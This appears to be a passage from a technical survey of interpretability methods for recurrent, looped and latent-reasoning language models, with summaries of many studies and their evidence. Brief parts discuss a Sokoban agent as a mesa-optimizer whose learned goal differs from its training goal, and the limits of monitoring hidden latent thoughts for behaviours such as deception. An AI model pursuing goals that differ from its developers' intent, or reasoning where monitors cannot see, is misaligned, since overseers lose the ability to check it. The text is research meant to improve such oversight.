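Tokens' contributions to a Mamba state add up, so a single subtraction removes one token's contribution. This doesn't work in simple RNNs, LSTMs or GRUs (gated recurrent units, which resemble LSTMs but keep one state vector instead of two), because contributions don't simply add up in these older recurrent networks. These networks fit the term "fully recurrent" most strictly, because they lack Mamba's short convolution.

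A nonlinear recurrence has no exact counterpart to Mamba's hidden attention matrix, because a token's contribution to the state depends on how it is measured. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at zero and follows $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} + x_t)$. After two inputs of 1, the state is 0.94. Without the first input it would be 0.76, which suggests that the first input contributed 0.18. But if the first input is kept and the second is set to zero, the state is 0.64, which suggests that the first input contributed 0.64.

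An approximate counterpart exists for small changes. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) use it in *ParaRNN* to speed up training. They guess all the states of a sequence at once, replace the update at each guess with its best linear approximation, solve the resulting linear recurrence in parallel, and repeat. Three rounds were enough for their networks. The recurrence solved in each round has the same form as Mamba's, with the Jacobian $J_t$ (the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one) in place of $A_t$. An investigator could also multiply Jacobians to estimate how a change at one token affects a later state. In the example, this method predicts that removing the first input would lower the final state by 0.05, but the true drop is 0.18.

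Ablation, patching and probes don't require linearity, so researchers can use them unchanged in these networks. But if they copy the states of all layers from one run to another, the second run continues as the first would have. Researchers learn something only by changing part of the state, and it is hard to know which part to change.

### Fixed points and line attractors

One way to find the important parts is to study where the state settles when no new input arrives. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this for networks that classify reviews as positive or negative, in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. A network whose state is a single number, with the update $h_t = \tanh(1.2\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, can illustrate the three steps of the procedure.

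The first step is to find *fixed points*, states that the update $F$ leaves almost unchanged when the input is zero. A computer searches for them by minimizing

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of units. At $h = 0.5$ the update gives 0.537, so $q$ is 0.0014. Adjusting $h$ brings $q$ down to zero at 0.659. Searches from other starting points find −0.659 and 0.

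Next, one approximates the update near a fixed point $h^*$ by a linear one. With $\Delta h$ for the distance from $h^*$,

$$\Delta h_t \approx J_{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t.$$

In the example, $J_{\text{rec}}$ is the slope $1.2\,(1 - h^{*2})$, which is 0.68 at ±0.659 and 1.2 at 0.

The last step is to examine the eigenvalues of $J_{\text{rec}}$, which give the factor by which a displacement grows or shrinks at each token. With one unit, the eigenvalue is the slope. If an input moves the state 0.1 away from 0.659, the state is still about 0.068 away after one token and 0.046 after two. Near 0, displacements grow. The network therefore moves towards one of two stable states and can store one bit.

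A network with many units has many eigenvalues, each with its own direction. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ corresponds to a memory of roughly $1/|\ln|\lambda||$ tokens. This is 2.6 tokens for an eigenvalue of 0.68, about 100 for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999. If an eigenvalue is very close to 1, the state stays wherever an input leaves it along that direction. A *line attractor* is a row of such fixed points, and it can store a quantity instead of a single bit.

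Maheswaranathan and colleagues found line attractors in LSTMs, GRUs and two other kinds of network trained on three collections of reviews. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, about 500 fixed points lay along a curve. Information lasted about 1,000 tokens along the slowest direction and about 100 along the next two, while the average review had 175 words. Positive words pushed the state one way along the curve, negative words the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. The output weights lined up with the curve, so the network was mostly counting positive and negative words.

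Near a fixed point, this analysis lets the network's state be approximated as a sum over tokens, which the nonlinearity otherwise prevents. A word read $k$ tokens ago contributes $(J_{\text{rec}})^k J_{\text{inp}}\,x$. The approximation was off by about 10% for a single step, but the errors accumulated, and the linearized LSTM classified whole reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the task requires little nonlinearity.

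The accuracy scores also support the counting explanation. On IMDB reviews, a classifier that ignores word order scored 88.5%, better than all four kinds of recurrent network. On Yelp, it scored 93.4% and the LSTM 95.1%, a gap that could come from handling phrases such as "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied such phrases in a GRU trained on an artificial task, in which "extremely" affects the next word and "not" affects the next four. Like the earlier networks, the GRU had a line attractor. It also had decaying directions that the analysis linked to the two modifiers.

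The evidence for the line attractor is descriptive, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues didn't move the state along the attractor while the network read a review to see whether its prediction changed. They also don't give the number of units in their networks. The method is still used for text classifiers. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that the line becomes a triangle for three classes and a higher-dimensional shape for more. None of these studies applies the method to a large language model, which would have to track far more than a few running totals.

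### Extracting a finite automaton

Some networks store discrete facts, which a finite automaton can describe more directly. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the input symbol. Two states are enough to decide whether a string contains an even number of ones. Barez and colleagues liken today's circuit discovery to research from the 1990s that extracted automata from recurrent networks.

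The early methods divided each unit's range into intervals and treated every combination as a possible state. With two intervals per unit, 8 units give 256 combinations and 100 units give about $10^{30}$. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoid this growth by dividing the space only where necessary. They use L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of answers: whether the network accepts a given string, and whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string. They get the first by running the network, but nobody can check the second completely.

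Weiss and colleagues approximate the second answer by comparing the proposal with a rough automaton built from the network's own states. At first, this rough automaton treats the whole state space as one region. They run the relevant strings through the network when the two automata conflict. If the proposal was wrong, L* uses the counterexample to revise it. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions in two. Each split adds only one region, however many units the network has, so the method also works on GRUs and LSTMs with large states.

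Some of the networks had perfect accuracy on their training and test data, but the extraction produced strings that they misclassified, showing that they had not learned the intended language. An auditor would want these strings because ordinary testing had missed the fault. The method can't certify that no faults remain, though, because the network may differ from both automata even when they agree. For some networks, the automaton also grew past 30,000 states, so the researchers set limits on time or size.

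Weiss and colleagues tested networks that accept or reject strings from simple languages. An automaton for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 would have 50,000 possible transitions from every state, and the model outputs probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting strings. The automaton also summarizes the network's behaviour without identifying the units responsible for it.

### Units that carry grammatical number

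Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, identified such units in an actual language model. The model had two LSTM layers of 650 units each and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and was trained on Wikipedia text. It had to choose the singular or plural form of a verb after phrases such as "the boy near the cars", where the nearest noun differs in number from the subject.

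They set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time. Two units in the second layer stood out:

| Unit set to zero | Example of subject and nearest noun | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 776 | "the boys near the car" | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| 988 | "the boy near the cars" | 87.2% | 54.2% |

Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Removing either unit did not affect simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", because other units also carry the number of the most recent noun. Removing ten of these short-range units reduced accuracy on simple sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten.

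The two long-range number units use the LSTM's gates to protect what they store. When the subject appears, the input gate opens and the unit records the subject's number. The input gate then closes, and the forget gate stays near 1 until the verb, so that the number of "cars" can't overwrite that of "boy". To find what controls the gates, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. Unit 1150, which had one of the highest weights in the regression, was active from the subject to the verb, even when another verb came between them. It had unusually strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and unusually strong negative connections to their input gates. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes both number units to keep their contents.

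This account explains both what information the network moves and how it controls that movement, a step that attribution graphs leave out. But the evidence for this step is weaker than the evidence for the number units. Removing all the syntax units together reduced accuracy on most of the difficult tasks, but the search that removed units one at a time didn't single out unit 1150. The evidence for that unit's role comes from its activity and its weights. A path-patching experiment could test this role by changing only the signal from unit 1150 to the number units' gates.

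Lakretz and colleagues found that the long-range units almost always stored the correct grammatical number, even when the network chose the wrong verb form, and they suspect that the short-range units interfered. The key findings held for networks with other random seeds and settings, and *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) extended the work to sentences with one dependency inside another. However, a language model with 1,300 units is tiny by current standards, and removing units one at a time could easily fail in a larger model if more units tracked number.

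### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid to get each one onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several researchers have studied DRC(3,3), an agent that learned the game by trial and error without a built-in model of its rules. It has about 1.29 million parameters in three convolutional LSTM layers. Each layer's state is a grid that matches the board, with 32 channels, and small filters called kernels update each square from its neighbours. The agent runs the three layers three times before each move, so it also has some recurrence over depth. It solves more puzzles when given extra time before the first move, which suggests that it plans.

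Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for the agent's plan. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either probe can also predict "never". Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time.

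Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these routes by building levels with a short and a long route to the goal. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30% for random vectors of similar size. It pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

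Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on ordinary difficult levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 86%, and changing the network's state along the probe's directions altered the agent's action as intended 49% of the time. The probe for the agent's own directions scored 72%, but the same intervention with it worked only 7% of the time. The box intervention often failed when the new push would have trapped a box. Its success rate rose to 82.5% if any of the three alternative directions counted as a success.

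A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the same group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) replaced the probes with a simpler method, inspecting all 96 channels. They found that many directly represent a direction of movement. If the "right" channel for boxes is strongly active on a square, the agent will push a box right from there. Changing these box channels redirected the agent in 86% of cases. For the agent's own movements, the rate was 53%, compared with 21% for the earlier probe on the same lenient measure. The researchers think the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

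Erasing what the 59 channels that represent paths had stored from earlier steps lowered the rate of solved puzzles by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 11%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41%, so the difference wasn't due to the number of channels.

Because the plan is visible in single channels, the researchers could read the planning method from the weights. Some kernels start short path segments at boxes and targets. Others extend each segment one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activity, which the same kernels pass back along the path until it disappears. When two routes compete, connections between the direction channels let the stronger route suppress the other. When the researchers cut the connections between "down" and "right", both routes stayed active.

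This understanding also allowed a new kind of intervention. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending kernels by 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level. The researchers also found the main mechanisms in four other training runs, although 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained.

The researchers present the agent as an example of a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. One safety concern is that such a system's goal could differ from the one its developers trained it for. The Sokoban agent shows a small difference of this kind. Training penalizes every move, but the path channels don't represent the length of a route. The agent usually chooses short routes only because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

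The evidence for an internal plan is strong, but whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer depends more on definitions. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the agent did not search by comparing the values of several complete plans, and the later account describes competition between path segments. Some people would call this optimization and others a good heuristic. The method of analysis benefits from a state laid out like the game board. A recurrent language model's state has no such layout, and none of these studies tries the method on one.

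### Memory by magnitude

Probes and steering vectors work best when each piece of information has its own direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small GRUs that don't store information this way. The networks had 48 to 1,024 units and learned to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, chosen from 30, with at least 95% accuracy.

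Csordás and colleagues first used distributed alignment search to look for a separate set of directions for each position in the sequence. If "b" in position 2 has its own directions, replacing the values along them should change only that symbol. This worked in the large networks and failed completely in the small ones. Directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols worked in more networks, but not in the smallest.

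The gates of the small networks suggested an explanation. They close gradually as the sequence goes on, so each new symbol enters the state at a smaller scale. In a simplified version, the state after "a b c" would be

$$h = e_a + 0.1\,e_b + 0.01\,e_c,$$

where $e_a$ is the vector for "a" in any position. The output layer picks the largest component, "a". The network then receives "a" as its next input and uses it to remove that component, which leaves "b" as the largest. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

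To change position 2 from "b" to "d", one would add $0.1\,(e_d - e_b)$. Csordás and colleagues learned the symbol vectors and the scale for each position, then tried such changes:

| How they changed a symbol | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Directions for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
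| Vectors scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

A version that couldn't learn the scales reached only 21% with 64 units, so the scaling matters. Scaled vectors also work in the largest networks (last row), even though these have separate directions for each position. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show that the network uses the representation the intervention is based on.

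The small networks are a counterexample to the strong claim that neural networks represent everything as directions. Their state is still a sum of vectors, but the positions do not each have their own directions. This makes monitoring harder. With 64 units, neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could recover the whole sequence from the final state at once, although the GRU itself could. Steering is also harder because the strength of a vector partly determines which position it affects. In the simplified example, a change ten times too large would disturb the first symbol.

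Csordás and colleagues say the representation suits sequences that a network recalls in order, but that its usefulness for realistic tasks is unclear. They suspect it could also arise in transformers and state-space models, where many features share a limited number of dimensions, but they haven't tested this.

### Nonlinear language models in 2025 and 2026

These experiments used small networks partly because nonlinear recurrence was slow to train. Danieli and colleagues' parallel method was up to 665 times faster than a simple sequential implementation. They used it to train LSTM and GRU language models with 7 billion parameters. The models predicted text about as well as transformers and Mamba-2 models of similar size.

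xLSTM, a 2024 successor to the LSTM, has two kinds of layer. According to *M²RNN* (2026), the sLSTM layer has a vector state and a nonlinear update, while the mLSTM layer has a matrix state and a linear update. (*ParaRNN* mistakenly swaps the two names.) M²RNN itself combines a matrix state with a nonlinear update for language modelling. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) replaces the chain of updates with a balanced tree and is tested on formal-language tasks such as counting and long-range retrieval.

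Nobody seems to have published a circuit study of these newer models. The older findings can't simply carry over, because the changes that make training faster also restrict what circuits can form. Danieli and colleagues kept the Jacobians manageable by simplifying their LSTM and GRU cells so that, much as in Mamba, the numbers in a state don't mix with one another. In a layer where each unit's gates depend only on that unit's own past, unit 1150 couldn't directly control the gates of units 776 and 988. The signal would have to pass through another layer, so anyone looking for the same circuit would need to trace connections between layers as well as within them.

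## Looped models and models that reason in hidden states

Some language models repeat their layers before each output, as the Sokoban agent does, but on a larger scale. Others feed their hidden vectors back in as input. Both kinds are transformers, so researchers can patch, probe and ablate them with existing methods. The results are harder to interpret, because one set of weights may do many jobs and because steps that would otherwise appear as text exist only as vectors.

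### The two designs

Geiping and colleagues introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, in 2025. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, describe how such a model works. A few ordinary layers, the prelude, turn the tokens into vectors $e$. A middle block then runs repeatedly on a state $z$ that starts as random noise, and a few final layers, the coda, turn the last state into a prediction. If the block has four layers, $B_1$ to $B_4$, pass number $r$ computes

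$$z_r = B_4(B_3(B_2(B_1([z_{r-1},\, e]\,W_I)))).$$

The matrix $W_I$ combines the previous state with $e$, so the block receives the original input on every pass. Ouro, another looped language model, lacks this input injection and loops its whole stack of layers.

The other design is Coconut, by Hao and colleagues. It uses the last hidden vector directly as the next input, without converting it into a token and back:

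$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = h_t.$$

$F$ runs the whole transformer on the question $x$ and the vectors so far, and returns the final-layer vector at the last position, called a latent thought. After a fixed number of latent thoughts, usually six, the model returns to ordinary text to give its answer. Training starts from written solutions and replaces the written steps one by one with latent thoughts (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*). A related model, CODI, passes each thought through a small extra network and learns to match the hidden states of a version that writes out its reasoning.

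### What repetition does to an intervention

A looped model that runs a four-layer block 32 times has 128 layer applications but only four sets of weights. Patching the second layer's output in pass 10 directly affects one of these applications, while editing that layer's weights affects all 32 of its uses. "Removing the second layer" could therefore mean removing it from one pass or from all 32, so researchers have to say which they did. Looping also adds connections to search. The 128 layer applications have 8,385, counted in the same way as Mamba-370m's 1,225.

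Patching a model's state and editing its weights can have very different effects, even if the two changes look equally large. Suppose the state is a single number, and each pass halves it and adds an input of 1, so that it settles at 2. Adding 1 to the state after pass 8 changes its value after pass 32 by less than a ten-millionth, while adding 1 after pass 30 changes it by 0.25. Editing the weight so that each pass keeps 60% of the state instead of half makes the state settle at 2.5, and further passes don't undo the change.

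Some real models behave a little like this. Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models on 256 maths questions and measured how far the state after each pass was from the state after 128 passes. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model retrofitted with a loop settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting. In the retrofitted Llama, the linear part of the update roughly halves what it carries over on each pass, though this estimate ignores the attention and MLP layers. The settled state is a cycle through the layers of the looped block, because each layer has its own fixed point. Each layer's attention pattern also stays nearly the same from pass to pass.

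In such a model, if patching an early pass has no effect, that is poor evidence that the early passes don't matter, because later passes receive the original input again and may undo the change. Backup heads cause a similar problem, but here the backup is the same layer on its next pass. Patching a layer in every pass at once avoids the problem.

Weight edits have a different problem. In a looped model, a layer edited with ROME would receive a slightly different key for the subject on each pass until the state settled, and nearly the same key after that. An edit calculated from one pass might therefore fail on the early passes and write the new value repeatedly on later ones. Any side effects on other facts would also repeat. Blayney and colleagues didn't test this, since their main experiments observe the models without patching or editing them.

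Gradients for shared weights need similar care because each one is a sum over the weight's 32 uses. Two uses with opposite effects can cancel and make an important weight look irrelevant. Attribution patching still works for single applications because it uses gradients with respect to activations.

Investigators can also change the number of passes in a looped model, an intervention that ordinary transformers don't allow. Blayney and colleagues trained small models with at most 16 passes, varying how much of the state they carried over. Beyond 16 passes, predictions stayed stable for much longer when the model carried over a quarter of the state, but got worse when it carried over all of it. Adding passes to an unstable model may therefore produce behaviour that the model never shows in normal use.

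### Following a computation through the loop

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) tested whether each pass through the loop performs one step of the reasoning, using a task with a known answer at every step. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, then asks which node lies a given number of steps from a starting node. The researchers trained models of up to about 26 million parameters from scratch on this task alone.

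A four-layer block applied eight times solved the task in all five training runs, while an ordinary 32-layer transformer with eight times as many parameters solved it in none. But at a lower learning rate, the ordinary transformer succeeded in four of five runs, so looping seems to make the solution easier to learn without being necessary for it.

Linear probes showed that the two models solve the task differently. In the looped model, the intermediate nodes became readable one after another over successive passes, a pattern Sesodia and colleagues call a staircase. In the ordinary transformer, on a four-step question, no node beyond the start was readable in the first 25 layers, and then all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30. The number of steps the looped model took per pass depended on how many passes it had in training. With 16 passes, it took about one step per pass in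 two of the three runs examined, but with only four, it fitted several steps into each. An investigator therefore can't assume that the third pass contains the third step.

The probes also found information that the model was no longer likely to output. When Sesodia and colleagues stopped the loop early and applied the model's own output layer (the logit lens), it assigned a probability of at most 0.10 to nodes the walk had already moved past. The probes could still decode those nodes for about two more passes through the loop.

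The state at the last two positions determines the model's answer. They tested this by replacing it with the state from a run that started at a different node of the same cycle. For six-step questions, replacing it after the second pass or any later pass always produced the other run's answer in two of the three trained models. In the third, this was true only from the sixth pass on.

A harder version of the test was less successful. If the state records only the current node, copying it into a prompt with a different cycle should make the model continue from that node along the new cycle's links. This happened in only one of five training runs, and in none with the 16-pass model. The state may contain more than the current node, such as part of the route ahead, or it may encode the node in a way that depends on the cycle. The experiments support the staircase but don't fully establish the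 simple algorithm it suggests.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu and colleagues had looked for something similar in Huginn by decoding its states with the logit lens and with the model's own coda. According to Sesodia and colleagues, Lu's group found little evidence of a chain with one step per pass.

The choice of method may be part of the reason, since Lu and colleagues trained no probes. Even in Sesodia and colleagues' small models, the logit lens followed every step in only one training run for each number of passes. The layer at which one reads the state can also matter. Blayney and colleagues found that, in Ouro's later passes, the first layers move the state away from a form the output layer can read, and the last layers bring it back. Training differs too. Huginn is trained on ordinary text with a randomly varying number of passes, which does less to encourage one step per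 pass. The staircase was found in small models trained for one task, and general language models may not have one.

Even a small model trained to answer multi-step questions may not show its intermediate steps. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) studied a looped model with 30 million parameters, trained on 2,000 invented facts. Each question required chaining up to ten facts. The right answer typically became the top prediction after one pass for the shortest questions and after four for the longest, but the intermediate entities never became readable through the output vocabulary. A trained probe might still find them. When the right answer took the lead, the gap between the top two logits usually widened by about 6 to 8 in a single pass. Lam-Muir didn't test whether the model uses this sudden change.

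### Whether the answer needs the latent thoughts

It makes sense to check that a model needs its latent thoughts before decoding them. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about which category something belongs to, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Coconut version of GPT-2 small scored 98.0%, compared with 74.2% for a version that wrote out its reasoning and 76.0% for one that answered immediately. Hao and colleagues had attributed Coconut's advantage to searching several possible paths at once.

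When Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent reasoning early, the models almost always gave the same answers to logic puzzles, even with no latent thoughts. They then trained models to answer immediately, after written reasoning or after latent thoughts, so that all three modes had the same training. On two sets of logic puzzles, latent thoughts made no difference to Coconut's accuracy and changed CODI's by at most 0.4 points. The advantage therefore probably came from training on the reasoning steps, not from extra computation before answering.

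On arithmetic word problems, by contrast, the models did need at least some of their latent thoughts, but these thoughts didn't always improve accuracy. In the models that could answer in all three ways, latent thoughts raised arithmetic accuracy by 5.9 points in the best of four cases, while answering at once did slightly better in two of the four.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated the removal test with two useful controls. Their "pause" model has the same training schedule as Coconut but replaces each latent thought with a learned token that is the same for every question. The network still does some computation at those positions, but it doesn't feed the result of one into the next. The other control is a Coconut model whose training mixed the stages of the schedule. Removing the thoughts hardly affected logic puzzles, except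 for a drop of about four points in the mixed-schedule GPT-2 model. The effects on arithmetic were mostly large:

| Model | GPT-2 small, with thoughts | Thoughts removed | Llama-3.2-1B, with thoughts | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| Coconut, mixed schedule | 30.8% | 39.1% | 51.7% | 49.4% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 44.6% | 23.5% |
| Pause tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% | 26.8% | 3.9% |

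The pause version of Llama lost most of its accuracy even though it never fed a thought back into itself, so a large drop doesn't show that a model reasons through a chain of thoughts. Removal may also give the model an input format it didn't train on, which could account for some of the loss. The mixed-schedule model may be less affected because it also trained on examples with fewer latent thoughts, and it might fall back on written steps when the latent thoughts are removed.

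### Reading the thoughts

For arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe passed each thought through the output layer and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. They then worked backwards from the final answer, checking whether the numbers in each step of a correct solution appeared at earlier positions. One problem requires 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, and the top tokens at three of the positions were 30, 40 and 70, in that order.

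The search found a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly. These figures count any number that appears in the question as found, even if no thought contains it. Without this allowance, the rate was 65% for the GPT-2 version of Coconut but only 8% to 17% for the other three models, which mostly encode results and not the numbers that go into them. The allowance also makes one-step problems trivial when the model answers correctly, because the search finds the answer in the output and everything else in the question.

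As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps, and found one of five only 2% to 8% of the time. This shows that the top ten tokens don't contain every possible solution. But a solution to another problem mostly uses numbers that aren't in the question, so it gains little from the allowance. A fairer control would combine the question's own numbers in the wrong way.

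Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method doesn't need a known solution. They guess which calculation a thought encodes, change a number in the question and check whether the decoded result changes accordingly. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this produced a full solution for 93% of correctly answered problems when at least one of three checks had to succeed at each step, and for 67% when all three had to. The method found a full solution up to 62 percentage points less often when the model's answer was wrong, so a missing solution could serve as a warning sign. The test shows that the decoded numbers depend on the question. It can't show that the answer depends on the thoughts, because it doesn't change them directly, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does.

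Aswal and colleagues' controls give more reason for caution. Earlier researchers had treated readable intermediate results in CODI as evidence of a scratchpad, where the model stores numbers for later steps. In the GPT-2 versions, the pause model's thoughts matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's. A model trained only on written reasoning also showed some of the pattern when forced to use thought positions. In Llama, the mixed-schedule Coconut had the highest arithmetic accuracy of the latent models, yet its thoughts were no more readable than the untrained base model's.

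The evidence for search had the same weakness. Hao and colleagues made the model start writing after each thought and measured the probability of each category it might name. The probability was spread over several candidates at first, then concentrated on those that led to the answer, as expected from a search that explores many branches at once. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the pause model, which has no feedback between thoughts. In GPT-2, the mixed-schedule Coconut has this feedback but showed the reverse pattern. So the training schedule affects the pattern, and feedback isn't needed to produce it. This doesn't rule out search, because the model could search while it reads the question.

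### Changing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues next patched the thoughts, restoring activations from the original run while the model worked on a question with a different answer. They scored the result much as Zhang and Nanda did, but with KL divergence from the original output instead of the logit difference:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

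On logic puzzles, restoring the thoughts had no effect in the GPT-2 models, but restoring the question's positions had a strong effect. On arithmetic, restoring one thought did little, while restoring all six together gave the strongest recovery in both Coconut models and CODI. A researcher who patched only one thought at a time would have greatly underestimated the thoughts' influence.

In Llama, only CODI's thoughts had a strong effect of this kind. Restoring all of Coconut's thoughts recovered almost nothing, although removing them had cut its accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%. Coconut may need something at those positions but store little there about the particular question, which would explain both results.

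Aswal and colleagues also looked for the few directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive. Removing these directions made every model worse at arithmetic, while removing the same number of random directions did not. On logic puzzles, removing them did no harm, but strongly amplifying them changed the answers of some GPT-2 models more often than amplifying random ones did. They conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. The arithmetic result is good evidence for this. The logic result is weaker evidence because they multiplied the directions by up to 100, far beyond what the model normally produces. They acknowledge that such changes can mislead.

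Finally, the researchers tested whether the amount the thoughts change from one step to the next indicates how important they are. It seemed to in GPT-2, where the thoughts barely changed on logic puzzles, which most models could solve without them, and changed much more on arithmetic in the models that depended on feedback. But in Llama, Coconut's thoughts barely changed on arithmetic, even though removing them badly hurt performance. A monitor that ignored thoughts because they barely changed would have missed important ones in Llama.

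### Larger models

These experiments used language models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, fine-tuned separately for each task. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tried to improve their answers by adjusting the thoughts. One method moves the thoughts towards the representation of a written reasoning step. Another rotates an early thought towards the final thought from a similar training problem. A third takes a gradient step that should make the correct answer more likely, although Chang and colleagues don't explain how to choose this step when the answer is unknown.

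Accuracy rose in all 120 comparisons that Chang and colleagues report, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The consistency is encouraging, but the gains are small, and they report no error bars and no control that moves the thoughts in random directions. For comparison, the 95% intervals on Aswal and colleagues' arithmetic scores mostly extend about 2.5 points either side. Chang and colleagues say they tuned the strength of each method on separate validation questions, but for Qwen3-8B the validation scores are identical to the reported test scores, which suggests they may have tuned on the test questions.

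They describe early thoughts as "causal hubs", but their ablations support this only weakly. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first still changed 8.7%. Copying the whole sequence of thoughts from another problem changed just 2.5%, while copying written reasoning changed 95%. Adjusting a single early thought changed more than 20% of answers. Because this adjustment had a larger effect than removing every thought, it may be pushing the model into an unusual state instead of controlling its normal reasoning.

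Besides size, the way a model is trained may affect how well its reasoning can be decoded. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, so their thoughts may be readable because training modelled them on text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that vocabulary-based decoding may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Huginn is such a model, and Lu and colleagues found only limited evidence of interpretable latent reasoning in it, which is consistent with the warning.

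None of these studies tested a safety behaviour such as refusal or deception. Their models solved arithmetic and logic problems, followed links or answered factual questions, and the most informative decoding results relied on knowing the correct intermediate steps. A researcher studying a deceptive answer wouldn't know which steps to look for. Removing the thoughts, or replacing them all with those from a matched prompt, doesn't require knowing the steps, so these tests should be easier to apply to safety behaviours than decoding.

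## Why the tools lag, and why it matters

Researchers know less about how recurrent language models work than about how transformers do. They identified the roles of 26 heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, but the corresponding study of Mamba did not establish how the model rules out the wrong names. Sunku Mohan and colleagues describe the interpretability of state-space models as "relatively underexplored". Barez and colleagues still list basic questions as open, such as whether a recurrent state holds more features than it has dimensions, and how to trace a cause across state updates. The architecture may make these models harder to study, or people may simply have studied them less. More software and researchers would help much more in the second case.

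### What the architecture makes harder

The most serious architectural obstacle is that a recurrent state mixes all past tokens. Suppose a model has 48 layers and reads 20 tokens. In an attention layer, each token can draw on every earlier one, which gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 links between different positions, or 48 × 190 = 9,120 across the model. A recurrent layer passes its state only from each token to the next, which gives 19 links per layer, or 48 × 19 = 912 across the model. Mamba's short convolutions, which reach back three positions, would add 19 + 18 + 17 = 54 links per layer, bringing the total to only 3,504.

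The recurrent graph is smaller because each link carries more. In a 20-token sequence, cutting one layer's recurrent state between tokens 10 and 11 blocks everything the first ten tokens would have sent through that state to the last ten. Doing the same in an attention layer requires cutting 10 × 10 = 100 links, but one can also cut only the link from token 3 to token 17. After token 3 enters the recurrent state, every link that carries its contribution also carries contributions from other tokens, so cutting links can't remove it alone.

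For linear recurrences, unrolling the update avoids this problem. In Mamba, this recovers all 190 links between tokens in each layer, and Endy and colleagues used it to cut the connection from a subject to the last token. However, every channel has its own version of each link. An LSTM has no exact version of these links because the contributions aren't additive.

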